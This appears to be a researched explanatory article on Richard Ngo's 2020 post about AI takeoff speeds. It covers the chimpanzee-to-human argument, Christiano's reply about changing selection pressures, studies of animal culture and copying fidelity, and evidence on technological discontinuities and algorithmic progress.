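# Richard Ngo's "Continuing the takeoffs debate" and the argument from chimpanzees to humans

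## What does the jump from chimpanzees to humans say about AI, and what did Ngo set out to test?

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* is a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo about a comparison between human evolution and the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, a short time in evolutionary terms, and some writers on AI infer that machines may improve just as abruptly. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the human case is a poor guide because, for most of that period, evolution was not selecting for the abilities that now set humans apart, whereas AI developers will always select for useful systems. Ngo's post examines whether Christiano's argument holds up.

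The exchange is part of a longer debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative or superhuman capability. Most participants expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, to arrive during that period. Planning for takeoff depends on how sudden it is. A single jump in capability could give one company or state a decisive lead, and the first deployment could matter more than anything before or after it. If progress is gradual and visible, weaker systems will have changed the world before the strongest ones arrive.

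### Fast takeoff and continuous takeoff

Speed refers to calendar time, while continuity refers to whether progress keeps to its earlier trend. In 2018, the research group AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what extrapolation from the past would predict. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of the jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. The group's example is computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

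The speed of progress doesn't determine whether it is continuous. Suppose the best score on some task has doubled every six months for a decade. If it keeps doubling, it will rise about a thousandfold in the next five years, which is very fast but still continuous because it follows the trend. Now suppose a score has risen by 1 percent a year and then gains 22 percent overnight. That is a large discontinuity, equal to twenty years of progress at once, although the system has become only modestly better. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

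*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year it takes about 23 years. "Continuous" would be a better word than "slow", because Christiano's slow takeoff would still be faster than anything in the economic record. Ngo remarks that it is also much faster than any mainstream view of AI allows.

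World output is also an indirect measure of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts small and grows steadily faster than the rest, it has little effect on total output until AI is close to transformative. The first one-year doubling could then arrive without a four-year doubling before it, so AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used a more direct measure, the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He forecast that this would take about three years.

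### The chimp-to-human argument

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly five to seven million years ago, and both have evolved since. Chimpanzees have probably changed much less than humans, though, and the argument uses them as a stand-in for that ancestor.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to give the comparison its place in debates about AI. "Surprised by Brains", an essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in the book of their 2008 debate, imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans and who argue over what these newcomers might manage to do. An observer who extrapolated from the slow record of evolution would have guessed far too low. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long paper on what returns a mind can get from investing in its own improvement. Set out as premises,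 the argument runs like this:

1. Humans do science, build machines and reshape the planet. Chimpanzees do none of this, and no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output.
2. The two lines separated five to seven million years ago, which is about 1 percent of the time that animals have had brains.
3. Evolution can make only so many changes in that time, so the human brain must be a fairly modest revision of an ape brain.
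4. Among the possible designs for a mind, therefore, there are places where a modest revision brings an enormous gain in capability.
5. AI developers are also searching among designs for minds. They may come upon such a revision, and AI would then improve far more abruptly than its earlier record suggests.

Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks the difference lies mostly in the brain's algorithms, that is, in how it processes information. He reasons that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* (an early relative of humans) fourfold were enough to make a human, the evolutionary path would have been much shorter. In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, he takes the growth of hominid brains as a sign that better wiring had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and he warns against treating that growth as a direct measure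 of how intelligence scales with size.

That reading fits Yudkowsky's picture of a "hard" takeoff, in which an AI makes large gains through better computer science, using processors it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for a new chip factory. The human brain would be a biological precedent for gains from better design. The precedent indicates a direction but doesn't give quantities. Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson, an economist who preferred to extrapolate from well-measured growth curves, that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions.

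The gap between humans and chimpanzees exists partly because individual humans are smarter and partly because humans, once they could accumulate knowledge, inherited the discoveries of everyone before them. Yudkowsky listed this further complication among the paper's topics. The more of the gap accumulated knowledge explains, the less we can learn from the comparison about the returns to improving a single mind.

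### Two versions of the argument at AI Impacts

AI Impacts treated the evolutionary evidence under two headings. One, "Hominid variation", is close to the argument above: humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, the evolutionary distance is small, and so AI research may see a similar jump. AI Impacts answers that evolution does not seem to have been optimizing for the things humans are good at. It selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and by that standard it is quite unclear that humans surpass earlier hominids by much more than those hominids surpassed less refined animals. Optimizing for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were recognizably humanlike but somewhat worse at everything. AI Impacts also doubts that the human advantage comes mainly from individual intelligence,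 since groups with language can pool what their members know.

The "brain scaling" argument is that if the relevant difference between humans and their relatives is a larger brain, then performance climbs steeply with brain size, and AI systems should improve disproportionately when developers give them more hardware. The correlation between brain size and measured intelligence among people gives this some support. Yudkowsky puts the correlation at about 0.3 and notes many probable confounders, including childhood nutrition. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helps that much, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level. AI would jump suddenly only if large gains from hardware had just become possible, for instance because someone had found a crucial algorithm.

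That large exception leaves Yudkowsky's version of the argument mostly intact, because a developer can buy more processors in advance but can't use an idea that nobody has had. The case against his version therefore depends mainly on the other reply, about what evolution was and wasn't optimizing for.

AI Impacts judged both arguments weak but said that some findings could make them compelling. One would be evidence that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and that evolution had plausibly been optimizing for those abilities, perhaps indirectly. The group also wanted to know how much of humanity's success comes from individual ability rather than from sharing innovations across a population, and how brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence or to particular important skills. It based its judgment on its survey of other technologies,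 in which large discontinuities were rare.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano's general argument for a continuous takeoff is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect on the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample because they are, in some sense, slightly worse humans, yet their effect on the world is tiny. Christiano thought this was the best argument for a fast takeoff.

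Christiano begins his reply by arguing that making sophisticated tools, doing science and accumulating culture contribute little to a chimpanzee's survival and reproduction, so evolution was not primarily selecting for them. What helps a chimpanzee must overlap somewhat with what makes a human formidable, or humans would never have evolved, but the overlap is loose. He concludes that we should not be surprised if some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at technology or culture, since there was little selection pressure for such a change.

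Christiano gives two reasons why evolution would pass over an ability with such an enormous eventual benefit. First, a trait spreads because it helps its bearers now, regardless of how valuable it would be to their distant descendants. Second, selection acts far more on individuals than on groups. Human intelligence greatly benefits groups, but individuals gain much less from it, and someone who passes knowledge on to the next generation hardly benefits from doing so.

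The abruptness comes from another feature of evolution, which is that the returns to a skill can change quickly as a creature and its surroundings change. An ability that had made almost no difference to reproduction may begin to make a large one, and selection for it then goes from negligible to strong. Progress can therefore be smooth on whatever evolution is selecting for at the time and very sudden on everything else. Evolution was never selecting for world dominance, so humanity's sudden rise to dominance is not evidence of a sudden jump in what evolution was selecting for.

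Christiano argues that AI developers, unlike evolution, want useful systems at every stage. They therefore select for usefulness throughout, and he expects progress in it to be much closer to linear. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would have worked to make it useful. He allows that a change of target like evolution's often happens within a single training run, where stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a neural network in many small steps) may begin to improve a skill that it had not been improving before. But he denies that this happens to the machine learning community as a whole. His argument depends on this, because a field that could neglect a valuable skill for years and then turn to it all at once would behave much as evolution did.

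Christiano also limited how far the human case should change anyone's opinion. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that his story about selection is true in a world where intelligence has no inherent tendency to jump. If the story is true, we should expect a leap like the human one, so the leap had a probability of at least *p* in that world. Its probability in a world where intelligence does jump is at most 1, so observing it can multiply the odds in favor of inherent jumps by at most 1/*p*. Someone who starts at 10 percent and gives Christiano's story an even chance should end no higher than about 18 percent. Someone who starts at the same point but gives the story a one-in-ten chance could end as high as 53 percent. The strength of Christiano's reply therefore depends on how plausible his story is, and even a plausible story leaves open whether AI developers could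 make an oversight of their own. Yudkowsky replied in 2021, granting that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability but denying that we should therefore expect a smooth path by default.

### Ngo's question and his post

For some time, few people examined Christiano's argument in public. More than two and a half years after his essay appeared, Ngo asked on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, whether anyone had. In his question, *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds?*, Ngo called the argument fairly influential, "possibly disproportionately" so given its brevity, and said he found it moderately persuasive. Few of the answers had much substance. One just said "No", another linked to a reading group's recorded discussion, and another pointed to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a response to Christiano that a user called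 tristanm had written soon after the essay appeared. One respondent wondered whether there had been a jump at all, since the first humans may have done little better than other apes and come to dominate only after a long period of cultural development.

Ngo published his assessment on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong on 23 November 2020. He called Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument", a name Issawiki now uses too, and divided it into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been optimizing for cultural ability all along. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimize for whatever makes their AI systems more capable.

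Christiano had discussed technology, science and culture together, but Ngo focused only on culture, for two reasons. First, absorbing other people's knowledge and building on it is an integral part of intellectual work, so an account of culture already covers much of what matters in technology and science. Second, it is much clearer what early culture would look like than what early science would look like. Biologists can look for imitation, teaching and simple language in living animals, and try to explain why a species lacks them.

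Each claim then became a question:

- Could a simple change make chimpanzees, or some other animal, far better at building up culture?
- Will people consistently pursue every change to their AI systems that is both simple and powerful?

Christiano's argument depends on a "yes" to both questions. If no simple change was available, evolution did not overlook an easy gain, and something else must explain the long wait for human abilities. If AI developers will also leave simple and powerful changes untried for long periods, they could produce the same kind of jump when they try them. Ngo found it very difficult to state either question precisely enough to settle, but he put the probability of a "yes" at 50 percent for the question about animals and 30 percent for the question about AI developers.

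## Could a simple change have given other animals culture much earlier?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo reaches even odds on this question by sorting the skills behind human intelligence into three sets. General cognitive skills include memory and abstraction. Social skills include recognizing faces and reading others' emotions. Cultural skills, chiefly language, imitation and teaching, let individuals pass knowledge to one another. Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural skills that he believes set off the rise of humans. He also points out that no other animal seems to have even a primitive language, including parrots, which are physically able to form words.

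Humans acquired these skills soon after their line split from the chimpanzees', so it is odd that no other species has come close. Ngo considers three explanations and gives each a very rough credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability) that it is the most important one:

- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose general and social skills are below the human level (40 percent). The value of culture would then climb steeply once the other skills were good enough, and AI capabilities might climb in the same way.
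- Cultural skills would have been useful, but evolution did not directly select for them (45 percent). This is the explanation that Christiano's reply needs.
- Cultural skills are too complex for such species to acquire (15 percent). Ngo counts this in favor of a fast takeoff too, because developers might add important abilities to an AI quickly once it had the prerequisites.

### How much accurate copying matters

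Ngo supports the idea that culture was of little use to other animals mainly with a calculation about copying. Suppose a skill passes from one animal to a second, from the second to a third, and so on, and each attempt to learn it succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is then 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make a skill last much longer, leaving more time for an animal to improve it.

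A small improvement in copying fidelity lengthens the chain substantially only when fidelity is already near perfect. Going from 50 to 55 percent lengthens it from 2 attempts to about 2.2, and real copying is probably well short of Ngo's 90 percent. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) judge that fidelity that high is rare in humans and even rarer in other animals. Even birdsong, one of the most accurate cases known, has an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation.

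Traditions last anyway because learners have more than one individual to copy. In Enquist and colleagues' models, if each learner can copy only one randomly chosen individual, a skill dies out unless it brings an implausibly large survival benefit or animals readily reinvent it. Suppose instead that each learner tries with *n* different individuals, that a share *x* of the population has the skill, and that each attempt to copy a skilled individual succeeds with probability *p*, the fidelity. The share in the next generation is then 1 − (1 − *px*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the skill persists only if *pn* is greater than 1. With two individuals to copy, the skill vanishes at a fidelity of 50 percent, settles at about a third of the population at 55 percent, and reaches 56 percent of the population at 60 percent. This fairly abrupt change occurs at levels of fidelity that animals might plausibly have.

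Ngo cites the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland for the claim that the usefulness of culture increases "exponentially" with fidelity, but they found a threshold. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group's whole stock of skills. The group starts with two simple skills from a pool of ten. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another skill from the pool, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. The loss rate represents fidelity, since skills that animals copy accurately disappear less often.

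Culture did not accumulate when more than half of the steps were losses. It accumulated slightly at a loss rate of 0.5 and much more at 0.4. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variance in a combined measure of how numerous, complex and useful the skills were. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of invention had no significant effect. The paper's exponential relationship is between fidelity and how long a skill lasts, but Ngo applies it to usefulness.

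The threshold also depends partly on the design of the simulation. Exactly one event happens at each step, so 0.5 is the loss rate at which gains and losses balance. At 0.4, the group gains about 60 skills for every 40 it loses and ends up with roughly a thousand. Lewis and Laland ran a second version in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. But neither version includes births or genes, so the simulations can't test whether a chimpanzee that copied slightly better than its neighbors would leave more offspring.

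*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes simulations in which brains and learning do evolve. When social learning was already widespread, large brains and more social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 85 percent. When animals began by learning mostly on their own, which is the more plausible start, the threshold rose to nearly 100 percent. The simulations were deliberately set up to be hard for social learners, so the exact figures may be exaggerated. The pattern fits earlier models with a "fitness valley", in which relying a little more on one another lowers fitness but relying heavily on one another raises it. This is the best support for Ngo's 40 percent. However, the valley is shallower for species that start with more social learning, and chimpanzees already have a good deal.

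A commenter on Ngo's post raised a different problem. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so even if the ability to pass on each skill jumps, it will jump at different times for different skills. The number of skills a species can pass on, which is what matters, might still rise smoothly. Ngo called this a good point and described his argument as an intuition that the simulations had backed up. He added that fidelity probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. For example, if a technique has ten parts and the learner must get them all right, a 90 percent success rate on each part gives a 35 percent chance of learning the whole technique. That chance rises to 60 percent at a 95 percent success rate, and to 90 percent at 99 percent. Complex skills would then become learnable quickly as copying improved, but over a range of fidelity rather than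 at a single point.

### Group size, trust and complexity

Ngo suggests another way culture could have suddenly become useful. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar argues that human brains grew because people had to handle larger social groups, and culture is plausibly worth more in a larger group. The condition *pn* > 1 shows one reason, since having more individuals to copy can preserve a skill that each learner copies badly. Laboratory experiments with people give some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of participants pass on things like paper airplanes and baskets. The results are more likely to improve over time in larger or partially connected groups, or when participants can teach or talk. Other experiments found that copying the successful solutions was enough for improvement.

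*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima et al., 2020) summarizes the main objections to Dunbar's account of brain growth. Social complexity correlates with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, but neuron numbers and connections may matter more than size, and the results depend on which variables researchers include in the analysis. Keeping up a few long-term relationships may also take more brainpower than living among many individuals. Ngo's inference mostly holds despite these objections, because it needs only the claim that bigger groups get more out of culture. It would support a sudden rise in AI capability much better if there were also reason to think that group size had increased suddenly.

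The other main possibility is that culture would have been useful all along, but evolution failed to produce it. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so a mutation that makes one animal slightly better at speaking does little for it if no other animal understands. Trust is also a problem, because a speaker may deceive, and a listener who gets honest and useful information may never return the favor. Both problems weaken selection for language among individuals, even where the whole group would gain.

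Ngo doubts that this is enough to explain the absence of culture, because many altruistic behaviors have overcome the same obstacles, for example by starting within families and spreading from there. He notes that Laland's book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* proposes that language began this way. Because relatives share genes, a mother helps copies of her own genes when she tells her offspring something true and useful, so she has less reason to lie. If chimpanzees can evolve other kinds of altruism, and early culture would have been even more useful to them, it is hard to see why they didn't evolve culture too. By Enquist and colleagues' reasoning, a mother alone usually can't keep a tradition going, so if language began among kin, the young would have needed to learn it from several relatives.

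Despite these doubts, Ngo thought this explanation was the most likely. He found it "pretty plausible" that if people bred chimpanzees for a few thousand years, the animals could acquire useful cultural skills.

He found the role of complexity hardest to assess. Human syntax is recursive (phrases can contain other phrases), which might have required its own complex adaptations or might only reflect how our ancestors already thought. Infants' ability to learn language easily seems sophisticated, and chimpanzees may not have been able to acquire it if it relied on earlier selection for general cognitive skills.

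### What counts as a simple change?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that Ngo's question had an obvious answer. He argued that there were simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at culture, because otherwise humans would not have evolved. The only exception he saw was an extraordinarily lucky mutation that altered about fifty things at once. Shah thought the real question was whether people would fail to find the equivalent changes in AI.

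Ngo replied with a narrower definition of a simple change. It had to be one that a fairly short period of medium-strength selection specifically for proto-culture (early forms of abilities such as imitation, teaching and language) could produce, and it had to work without other changes such as bigger brains or better social skills. He suggested a period of 100,000 years, which is at most 2 percent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Human evolution doesn't settle whether such a change was possible, because our ancestors had millions of years and their brains grew as well.

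Ngo also imagined people breeding monkeys, always choosing the ones that seemed to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization, until the monkeys built one. He asked whether their progress would be much more continuous than ours was. He expected Christiano to say yes, but leaned slightly toward no himself. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees might already be so close to a sharp jump that breeding could no longer smooth it out.

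Shah expected smoother progress, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture. He also disliked Ngo's talk of evolutionary "oversights". He compared evolution to a physicist who has used a lot of mathematics and then learns abstract algebra much faster than a typical beginner. The physicist's algebra improves suddenly and their physics doesn't, but nobody would say they had overlooked algebra, because they had been trying to learn physics. Evolution, Shah said, was selecting for reproduction and not for proto-culture. He then asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little proto-culture would have more children.

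A weakness of Ngo's list is that the 40 percent and 45 percent items partly overlap. If a little culture brings a monkey no extra offspring, then culture is not useful to it *and* evolution is not selecting for it. We can separate the two by asking whether a breeder who wanted civilization would see each small step toward culture as progress. If so, Christiano's reply works even though the monkeys gain nothing. But if copying is too poor for anything to last, as in the simulations where the loss rate exceeds the critical value, the breeder may also see little progress for a long time. Rewarding accurate copying for its own sake would help, but only if the breeder already knew to reward it.

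Readers also disagreed about which side a "yes" would support. One thought a "no" would support Yudkowsky, since it would mean that our ancestors had crossed a sharp transition in capability, and larger neural networks might cross one too. Another thought a "yes" would support him, because if a simple change to a chimpanzee has such large effects, a simple change to a neural network might as well. This reader found it unclear why anybody would find a jump that required complicated changes. Shah had also read Ngo in this second way.

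Most of the confusion comes from two senses of "simple". In the first, a change is simple if only a small difference in design separates weak culture from strong culture. That is close to a premise of Yudkowsky's argument, and Christiano accepts something like it. Ngo's definition adds that the change was available long before it happened, to any process that selected for it. If the answer is "yes" in Ngo's sense, it supports Christiano only if the answer to Ngo's question about AI developers is also "yes". Otherwise it supports Yudkowsky.

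### What apes and other animals can learn

Nobody has run Ngo's breeding experiment, but researchers have compared what different species can do now. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 kinds of task. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved communicating, learning from a demonstration, and following another's gaze or intentions.

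| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Understanding intentions | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues took the results as strong support for the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", which says that young children have specialized skills for learning from other people, and that most of the other mental abilities that set adult humans apart come from using those skills. The largest gap was in learning from others, which fits Ngo's picture. The results fit less well with his view that chimpanzees have pretty good social skills, because the apes were also well behind toddlers at following a gaze and understanding intentions.

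We might expect a gap this narrow if a modest change to an ape had been enough, but there are reasons for caution. The children had been using language for about a year, and each participant had only three trials of learning from a demonstration. The children also beat the apes on several tasks about physical causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general.

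Some other species do about as well as apes on versions of the same tests. Pika and colleagues report that earlier work found this for two species of monkey. In their own study, eight hand-raised ravens performed much like adult apes on most of the scales. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago. If such different animals all stop at roughly the same level, perhaps culture is useful only to animals that have several abilities at once. It's also possible that tests built around human strengths are bad at measuring how other animals' abilities differ.

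More recently, researchers have tested whether animals can copy a skill they could not have worked out alone. Some researchers doubt that apes can. They argue that each ape reinvents a technique already within its reach, and that it mostly learns from others where to look or what to use. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch during 39 two-hour sessions, and 14 more chimpanzees learned the skill.

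The chimpanzees learned slowly. Every successful learner had seen at least nine demonstrations, and one chimpanzee saw 406 without ever solving the box. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found that even bumblebees can learn to open a two-step puzzle box from trained bees. Together the two experiments are evidence against the idea that copying a difficult skill requires human-level intelligence. They do not show culture accumulating, because people taught the first demonstrators a finished technique. However, in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees failed to acquire the skill under any of six social learning conditions, though that sample is too small to say much about the species.

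Homing pigeons also show simple improvement over generations. Their routes become more efficient when inexperienced birds repeatedly replace experienced ones, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the effect in simulated navigators that have no sophisticated communication or thought. Shortening a route is much simpler than combining many separate inventions, but the effect suggests that accumulation comes in degrees.

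Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, say that researchers now largely agree that all great apes have some kind of culture, but still disagree about how apes learn from one another and how well captive apes represent wild ones. Both of the large chimpanzee experiments above used sanctuary animals, which have often lost their mothers young and live close to people, either of which could affect how they learn.

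None of this work measures how many extra offspring result from slightly better copying, which is what Shah asked about. A comparison of orangutans offers indirect evidence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than zoo-housed Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary in the wild. If more chances to learn from others led to selection for better learning, as Forss and colleagues propose, then modest steps toward culture can help apes reproduce. But the two species may differ for other reasons.

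One candidate for the simple change comes from a hypothesis by the researcher Kliesch, which Moore (2025) discusses in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*. A curious young chimpanzee can go off and explore, whereas a human infant is alert for months before it can move around and spends that time watching its caregivers. This may set up a lasting habit of learning from other people. If so, part of the human advantage began with a change in the timing of development, which evolution could have made without selecting for culture.

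## Will AI researchers overlook simple changes as evolution did?

Christiano's reply also fails if AI developers will overlook simple and powerful changes for long periods. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that they won't. His example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks, and AI researchers then dismissed the potential of neural networks. So an idea can go unused because mainstream academics have decided it won't work, and not only because nobody has thought of it.

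Ngo suspects that no one would have predicted that chimpanzees would become much fitter by learning from one another before seeing an example of it. AI researchers do have an example, since they can look at people and ask which traits an AGI will need. Ngo grants this in a footnote, but adds that we have learned little from the example about how or why human intelligence works.

### How often technologies jump

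Ngo expected Christiano to answer that, historically, fields have often missed big ideas for years, yet finding them has rarely caused a sharp change in any measure people care about. The main evidence is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until April 2020), which covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. In 12 trends, or 32 percent, a jump of a century or more also broke clearly with a well-established pattern. Ten events produced all the jumps in this last group.

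AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump, so 32 percent is a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, finds "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a stricter check would confirm a third of those, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

Calling jumps "rare" may still be too strong. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that they were more common than she had thought, and that large, clear jumps accounted for about 14 percent of progress in the average trend. But her findings fit Christiano's argument well in one respect, because secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped more than measures of overall performance did. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy per unit of weight, but no clear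 jump in explosive power per dollar.

The history of superconductivity (electrical conduction without resistance) looks more like Ngo's case. Physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit, and a year later a related material passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A respected theory may have kept people from looking in the right place, much as *Perceptrons* did.

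The return of neural networks was less dramatic, at least on the one test that AI Impacts examined. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labeling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the ImageNet competition, but that trend covered just two years, so this is weak evidence. Computer chess has a longer record, which shows no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

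### When a late idea meets more computing power

Ngo doubted that other technologies were a good guide to AI progress. Engineers design a bridge in detail, but people contribute only high-level ideas to a modern AI system, and training determines most of the rest. Progress therefore also depends on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Compute has been growing exponentially, so the effect of an idea may depend on how much compute is available when someone thinks of it.

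Suppose, for illustration, that an idea is worth a fixed 100 units of compute. It doubles a budget of 100 units but adds only 1 percent to a budget of 10,000. Compute and insight are then *substitutes*, and finding the idea later, when budgets are larger, makes its arrival less noticeable. Now suppose the idea instead multiplies effective compute by *C*<sup>0.2</sup>, where *C* is the budget. The multiplier is about 4 when *C* is 1,000 and about 16 when *C* is 1,000,000, so a delay makes the jump bigger. In this case compute and insight are *complements*.

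There is also a neutral case, in which an idea multiplies effective compute by the same factor, say 3, at any compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes this in its main estimate of algorithmic progress, but notes that the gain from better algorithms could otherwise grow substantially with the budget.

Ngo was very uncertain, but his best guess in 2020 was that compute and insight had once been substitutes, because researchers built a lot of specialist knowledge into their systems. He thought they had plausibly become complements as researchers turned to general methods that make use of more compute. He also suggested that a fairer historical comparison would be with fields that rely directly on something getting exponentially cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

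In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models using the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. To reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the larger compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

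Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested were small and gave about the same benefit at every scale. The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. The move to Transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data made up 88 percent of that gain, measured logarithmically, and the benefits of both grow with scale.

Ngo's guess about complements looks right for the biggest advances, but the resulting jumps are smaller than they sound. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth, and the full 3,360-fold gain, if it had arrived in a single day, would equal about six. Both fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Three years of progress at once would still be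 a very large change in a field that moves this quickly, even though AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) questions the extrapolation because an earlier version of the work extended its results by about five orders of magnitude in compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past algorithmic progress has favored large scales, but suggest this may also be because researchers expected budgets to keep growing and so had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well on small ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ideas.

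A delay in finding an algorithm can also make its eventual benefit larger, which is what Ngo worries about. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that is worth a factor of 3 today but might be worth a factor of 100 if someone found it later, with more compute. But such a large benefit is harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM in 2026.

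Ideas like this are easiest to miss when budgets are small. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes tests in which advances that depend on large amounts of compute did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. A researcher who tried one on a small model might reasonably drop it. But if the benefit starts near zero and grows with scale, the first developers to adopt the idea will gain only a little at first, and their advantage will grow with their budgets. A big jump would require everyone to ignore the idea until long after it would have started to help.

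Ngo was asking how the value of a finished idea changes with the size of the training run. A separate question is whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for having fewer chips to run experiments on. The arguments above don't settle that question, which matters for whether AI can speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings of one attempt to estimate how well research labor can replace compute as inconclusive.

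### What developers can't see or can't specify

Ngo's next reason was that developers don't understand the low-level details of the networks they train, or what training does when it adjusts them. Their high-level intuitions have little connection to whatever makes the networks work, so they are more likely to miss an important idea. In a small example from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the separate benefits of the changes they tested multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold.

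Experts missed a simple change in how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended a way of using growing compute budgets that put too little into training data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 by recommending that data and model size grow equally. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to using small test models and leaving some parameters out of the count. The correction needed no new invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, slightly less than one year of growth, though it is unclear how many developers had followed the earlier advice. People do overlook simple changes, but this oversight lasted about two years, and correcting it caused no great leap.

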